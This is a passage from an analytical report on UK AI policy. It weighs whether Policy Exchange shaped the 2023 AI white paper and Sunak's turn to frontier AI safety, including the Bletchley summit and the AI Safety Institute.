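| No new AI regulator | A presumption against new regulators, and mergers of existing ones | The Lords committee, 2018 |
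| No new law at first | Policymakers should always consider codes, standards and self-regulation before statute | The government's Brexit white paper, January 2022 |
| Attention to outcomes and context | Judge regulators on outcomes, not process | The National Audit Office, describing British practice in 2015 |
| Central functions to coordinate regulators | A duty on regulators to report on how they collaborate, and a new Cabinet Office unit | The AI policy paper, July 2022 |
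| A sandbox for AI | A financial sandbox, mentioned as an existing success | Vallance's review, March 2023 |
| Five principles for AI | Nothing comparable | The AI policy paper, July 2022 |

Everything the two documents share also appears elsewhere, usually earlier. Booth was open about this. He summarised the government's own white paper of January 2022, *The Benefits of Brexit*, which had already called for proportionate, outcome-focused regulation and for regulators to work with businesses on technologies including AI. He described the challenge as turning those aspirations "into practical reality", and suggested ways to do it.

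Much of that agenda came from the Taskforce on Innovation, Growth and Regulatory Reform, a group of three Conservative MPs led by Sir Iain Duncan Smith. Boris Johnson had asked them in early 2021 to find regulatory benefits in Brexit, and they reported that June. In the UK government's *Prime Minister welcomes independent report on re-imagining regulation in the UK*, Johnson called their proposals "a valuable template" and asked Lord Frost, the minister handling Brexit, to take them forward. The government's *UK to seize Brexit opportunities and unleash innovation* (2021) launched a consultation in July as an initial response. All of this happened before Sedwill's project began in November.

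The taskforce's evidence contains a slight link to Policy Exchange. In *IEA TIGRR Submission*, published by the Institute of Economic Affairs, Sir Mark Boleat (2021), a former trade association head, criticised regulators for going after easy targets. He cited, in a footnote, a paper on better regulation that he had written for Policy Exchange in 2009. One footnote in another think tank's submission is weak evidence of Policy Exchange's influence.

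Other organisations have at least as good a claim to influence. The Institute for Government, a non-partisan think tank, said in *Brexit may provide regulatory opportunities, but ministers can't ignore the costs* that the taskforce's report "echoes large parts" of the institute's own recent work. The CBI wanted regulators to have a legal duty to promote innovation and to coordinate their digital rules. Its president, Lord Bilimoria, sat on the panel advising Sedwill's project, so some of these ideas may have come to Policy Exchange from business.

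The resemblance therefore mostly reflects a shared post-Brexit outlook. Ministers, business groups and several think tanks thought Britain should use its new freedom to write fewer detailed rules than the European Union and give regulators more discretion. Some of this thinking predated Brexit. In 2015 the National Audit Office, which audits public spending, was already contrasting a British approach based on risks and outcomes with more prescriptive EU law.

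The two documents differ on details. Booth wanted fewer and bigger regulators, whereas the government relied on the specialist knowledge of existing ones. He also wanted the National Audit Office to check whether regulators were collaborating, but the white paper's summary of its framework includes no such audit.

The most telling difference is over who should make political choices. Booth argued that regulators were increasingly weighing trade-offs that belonged to elected politicians. He wanted ministers to say how regulators should settle such conflicts, instead of just telling them to "have regard to a general or vague objective". The government's planned duty on AI came close to what he warned against, because regulators would have to give due regard to five broad principles and use their own judgement when, say, transparency conflicted with security. An official who had taken the design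 from Booth's report would probably have addressed this objection, since it is one of the report's main arguments.

### What a missing citation is worth

None of the white paper's 179 notes appears to cite a Policy Exchange publication. The bodies they cite include the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society; the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank on extreme risks; and the Regulatory Horizons Council, a committee that advises the government on new technologies. Booth's 2021 paper also cites the council, on nuclear fusion, which is another sign that Policy Exchange and the government were reading the same material.

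The lack of citations does not rule out influence, because officials seldom record who first suggested an idea to a minister. Sedwill's project held workshops and roundtables in the months before the July 2022 policy paper. Its panel included former senior officials, and some of what they said may have reached the people drafting the paper.

Equally, a citation doesn't prove influence. The government praised the AI Council's Roadmap warmly and still left out its more expensive requests.

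The absence of credit to Policy Exchange matters more here than it usually would, because the government credited other sources. It named the AI Council as a main source for the strategy and Vallance as the source of the sandbox, and it explained which parts of the white paper it had changed after consultation. If Policy Exchange had supplied something as recognisable as the sandbox, ministers would have had no obvious reason to hide it, since they had publicly praised the think tank's work on housing. Policy Exchange would also have had good reason to list the white paper among its successes.

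## Who turned the government towards frontier AI safety in 2023?

Rishi Sunak did more than anyone to turn the government towards the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In April 2023 his government was presenting these models mainly as a way to raise growth and improve public services, but by late May he was questioning the heads of the leading AI companies about catastrophic risks. In November he hosted an international summit on AI safety. His advisers and the companies influenced how he went about it, but the case that Policy Exchange played a part is very weak.

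### How a growth policy became a safety policy

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | The Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the 2021 security and foreign policy review, announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 29 March | The government publishes the AI white paper |
| 24 April | The Foundation Model Taskforce receives £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
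| 12 June | Sunak says the three companies will give the government "early or priority access" to their models |
| June | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, becomes the taskforce's chair |
| 26 October | Sunak announces plans for an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | The AI Safety Summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

Foundation models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are AI systems that can do many different tasks after being trained on huge amounts of data. At first the taskforce was mostly meant to give Britain its own capability in this technology. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the taskforce would spend its money on infrastructure and public procurement, and start its first pilots in public services within six months. Safety was among its aims from the beginning, but largely so that businesses and the public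 would trust the technology enough to use it.

The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), the official statement after the 24 May discussion, listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The next month, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* described the taskforce's job as leading "vital AI safety research". The government later renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute.

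Matt Clifford, an investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, described its results the following week to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). All 28 countries at the summit, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Nine companies agreed to let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. The countries also commissioned a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. South Korea and France agreed to host further summits.

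### What survived from the white paper

In the white paper, ministers had told regulators to look at how people use AI and not at the technology itself. The AI Safety Institute instead tests the model itself, before anyone has put it to a particular use. Clifford argued that this spares small firms from having to run checks they cannot afford on models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

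The white paper's approach stayed in place for everything else. Emran Mian, the senior official responsible for digital technologies, told the same hearing that existing regulators would deal with the harms AI causes in their own fields. He said the gap had been "on the safety side". The committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the King's Speech on 7 November did not include one. Mian said this was because the government had seen no evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed. But he could not tell Greg Clark, the committee's chair, whether the Electoral Commission had the powers to stop deepfakes disrupting an election.

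Ministers also applied the white paper's preference for voluntary measures to frontier AI. The testing agreement has no legal force, and Clifford accepted that in theory the companies "can renege and walk away from it tomorrow". By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), but it had not yet shown that its tests made AI systems safer.

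### Sunak and his advisers

The best evidence for Sunak's own role is TIME's account of the May meeting, which came from two people who knew what happened there. After a polite conversation about economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. He asked why they had signed a declaration that AI was as dangerous as pandemics or nuclear war. He invited them to the summit and got each to agree to give the government access to new models before release. However, the Center for AI Safety did not publish its well-known statement in those terms until 30 May, after the meeting. Either Sunak had seen it early or the two people misremembered which warning he raised.

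Clifford also attributed the decision to hold a summit to Sunak. By his account, the Prime Minister had noticed that existing models surprised even their creators, and that companies were about to spend 10 to 100 times as much on the next ones. Clifford had worked for Sunak and had reason to be generous. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government had no such tie, and in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* he also credited Sunak with starting an international conversation between governments.

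The final text of the declaration also supports this. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other countries to say AI could cause "catastrophic harm". The declaration those countries signed refers to catastrophic risks.

Sunak had political motives as well. The EU and the United States were already working on regulation, and frontier risk was a gap that Britain could fill, according to PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government's AI Safety Summit*. Another prime minister would probably have done something about frontier AI, since the G7 was discussing AI and the Americans were setting up their own institute. But Sunak still influenced the policy, because it is hard to imagine Britain organising a summit and setting up a £100 million testing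 body within months unless he had wanted them.

Henry de Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser in No 10. The UK government's biography, *Henry De Zoete*, and the Oxford Martin School's, *Henry de Zoete*, both credit him with leading the work on the summit and the institute. Both probably rely on his own account, but his job makes the claim believable. They date the job only to 2023, so they don't show whether he had started before the May meeting. He may have changed Sunak's mind or carried out a decision Sunak had already made.

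De Zoete's official biography lists no post at Policy Exchange, though his ties to Michael Gove, its first chairman, mean he could be mistaken for an alumnus. He was a special adviser under Gove in the education department, then digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Brexit. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reports that he worked closely with Dominic Cummings in both jobs. His earlier think-tank job was at Reform, where he researched health and transport from 2003, according to Powerbase's *Henry de Zoete*. His career owes more to Gove and Cummings than to any think tank. He is still influential, and in August 2026 he became director of the institute he had helped to set up, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*.

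Clifford's documented involvement began earlier than de Zoete's. The government announced in April 2023 that he would advise Sunak and the technology secretary on developing the taskforce, so he could have influenced Sunak before the May meeting. He also chaired ARIA. Clifford has not claimed to have changed the Prime Minister's mind, though an adviser speaking to MPs would be unlikely to make that claim.

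Hogarth made the policy work, but he did not start the turn to safety, because he was appointed after the meeting with the companies and Sunak's speech about access to their models. Mian credited him with building an advisory board that included Bengio and the head of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. The taskforce also hired researchers from universities and industry. Without those people, the government would have had access to models but few staff able to test them.

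### Was it capture by the AI companies?

The companies clearly influenced Sunak through their warnings, which he took seriously. In his June speech he said that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about the risks. The companies also limited the government's access to their models. TIME reported that officials asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that the companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property. The government settled for testing through a chat interface, on the condition that the companies kept no logs of the tests.

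Clifford gave MPs a different account, saying that the government had "not asked at this stage" for full weights because the testing did not require them. He may have been referring only to the negotiations then under way. Still, the difference is a reason to treat participants' testimony carefully, even testimony to Parliament.

Critics went further and said that the companies and their allies had set the agenda. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the campaign group The Citizens, called the taskforce "riddled with conflicts of interest". It pointed out that DeepMind's founders had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First, and that Bengio's Montreal institute had received millions of dollars from Google. It also objected to links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on catastrophic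 AI risk. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. By the group's figures, another researcher, David Krueger, had received about $2.3 million from such funders.

More than 100 civil society organisations made a related complaint in an open letter on the eve of the summit, saying that "narrow interests" dominated the event and that the people most affected by AI, including workers, had little say. The Ada Lovelace Institute's Michael Birtwhistle told PoliticsHome that the original plan had focused heavily on existential risk and biosecurity, and that the government had widened it over the summer after feedback.

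Clifford rejected the charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads its regulators to serve its interests. He argued that the largest companies had accepted more scrutiny while small ones faced no new burden. Mian thought critics had "massively oversold" the division between present and future risks. Clifford added that one of the summit's sessions had opened with a demonstration of a model giving less ambitious advice to people who seemed to be working class.

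The financial and personal links that critics point to are real, and the government should have been more open about how it handled them. But the links do not show that these people caused the turn to safety. Christiano, Bengio and Krueger joined the taskforce's work after Sunak had met the companies. The companies also did not need the summit to avoid an AI law, since ministers had already decided against one in the white paper. Capture better explains why the testing agreement was weak, since it depends on the companies' goodwill, than why the government sought an agreement.

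Researchers close to effective altruism had some influence on the content of the policy, mainly by supplying people who knew how to test models. They had been in and around government for some time. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, had once been seconded to the Cabinet Office, according to Lawfare's *Markus Anderljung*. The AI Council also wanted models tested before release. It had sent ministers a memo on large language models in December 2022, three months before the Refresh, and in April 2023 its paper *The UK foundation models opportunity* called for a "proving ground" to assess foundation models before deployment. The council has the strongest claim of anyone outside government to have prompted the taskforce, though it was thinking at least as much about national capability as about safety.

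### Tony Blair and William Hague

Former Labour Prime Minister Tony Blair and former Conservative leader William Hague published two joint papers through the Tony Blair Institute in 2023. The first, in February, covered science and technology in general and called for, among other things, dedicated advisers who would regularly be in the room with the Prime Minister. De Zoete's job fits that description, but so would almost any technology adviser's job in No 10.

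The second paper, *A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023), came out on 13 June and was entirely about AI. Its recommendations included several measures that the government had already announced or later carried out.

| Proposal, 13 June | Government position before then | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Sentinel", a national laboratory to test and understand advanced AI | A taskforce whose work included safety, and early access to companies' models | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |
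| The taskforce's head reports directly to the Prime Minister | The taskforce reports to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary | Largely in place already |
| More than £100 million for the taskforce | £100 million | £100 million over two years, then the same level of funding to the end of the decade |
| Close the AI Council | A promise in the white paper to review its role | The government announced its end on 7 July |
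| Wind down the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute | A central role for the institute in the 2021 strategy | The government still counted it as a partner in November |

The paper came out a day after Sunak's speech on access to models and almost three weeks after he had invited the companies to the summit, so it cannot have caused the turn to safety. It could have affected what the taskforce became. Sentinel was to examine the most capable models, recruit leading researchers and work with other countries, and the AI Safety Institute did all of these things. But Blair and Hague wanted much more than the government created, with Sentinel becoming the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and companies possibly having to submit models to it by law.

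The closure of the AI Council may not have resulted from Blair and Hague's request, although it came less than a month later. The UK government (2023) pointed out in its notice that members had been on fixed terms of up to three years and that the white paper had already promised a review. Neither Clifford nor Mian mentioned the Blair and Hague papers when answering more than a hundred questions from MPs. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the June paper made a permanent testing body easier to propose, and no one can show that Policy Exchange had even that much influence.

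### Two routes for Policy Exchange

The first possible route for Policy Exchange's influence is Sunak's past work there. He formed his view on frontier AI in the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT was about six months old and people who built such systems were publicly warning about them. Nothing he wrote at Policy Exchange is a plausible source for that view. Clifford and Mian did not mention Policy Exchange to MPs.

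John Bew, a Policy Exchange alumnus, is a slightly more plausible source of the think tank's influence. He had led the work on the 2021 Integrated Review and probably worked on the Refresh as well. The Refresh announced the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and the white paper cites the Refresh when discussing foundation models. If Bew put the taskforce into the Refresh, he helped to create the body that Sunak later used for safety.

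This would still not be nearly enough to show that Policy Exchange influenced the policy. The AI Council had already asked ministers to act on foundation models. Dame Patricia Hodgson, who linked the council to Policy Exchange, was not in the subgroup that wrote the council's April paper. Above all, the taskforce in the Refresh was supposed to build national capability, and its purpose changed after the Refresh, between April and June.

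### Policy Exchange's superintelligence report

On 9 June 2025, 19 months after Bletchley, Policy Exchange published *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (de Minckwitz, 2025), a report on how government should prepare for AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. De Minckwitz had been a special adviser in Downing Street and chief of staff to Oliver Dowden, Sunak's Deputy Prime Minister. De Zoete had advised both Dowden and Sunak on AI, so de Minckwitz had worked close to the people who carried out the 2023 policy and brought that experience from government to the think tank.

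City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department* set out the main proposals:

- An Office for Superintelligence would advise public bodies and audit how well prepared they were. Its model is the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent body that checks the government's finances.
- Every department would have an AI minister. Together they would form a "superintelligence council" and produce rolling five-year and ten-year plans.
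- Senior officials would have to take training in AI, and there would be new training programmes for people who wanted careers in advanced technology.

These proposals are mostly about the organisation of Whitehall, on which Policy Exchange had published for years, and much less about testing dangerous models. De Minckwitz had introduced the project in *Can AI do it better?*, an article that called for the civil service to move "from headcount to horsepower". The Adam Smith Institute (2023), also on the right, had published a paper on superintelligence two years before Policy Exchange took up the subject.

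The report also owed much to the people who had been active in 2023. It built on recommendations by Clifford, and Hague wrote the foreword. Blair and Hague had written in June 2023 that "incrementalism will not be enough", and De Minckwitz later warned that "incrementalism is no longer enough". Policy Exchange may have borrowed the phrase, but it is common enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

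The other backers were Dowden, the former Cabinet Secretary Simon Case, and Kanishka Narayan, a Labour MP who had been his party's head of technology policy. By February 2026 Narayan was the minister for AI, according to a photograph caption in Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026). Policy Exchange's report came too late to affect Conservative policy, but it now had a sympathetic minister in a Labour government. His appointment does not show that the government adopted any of the report's proposals.
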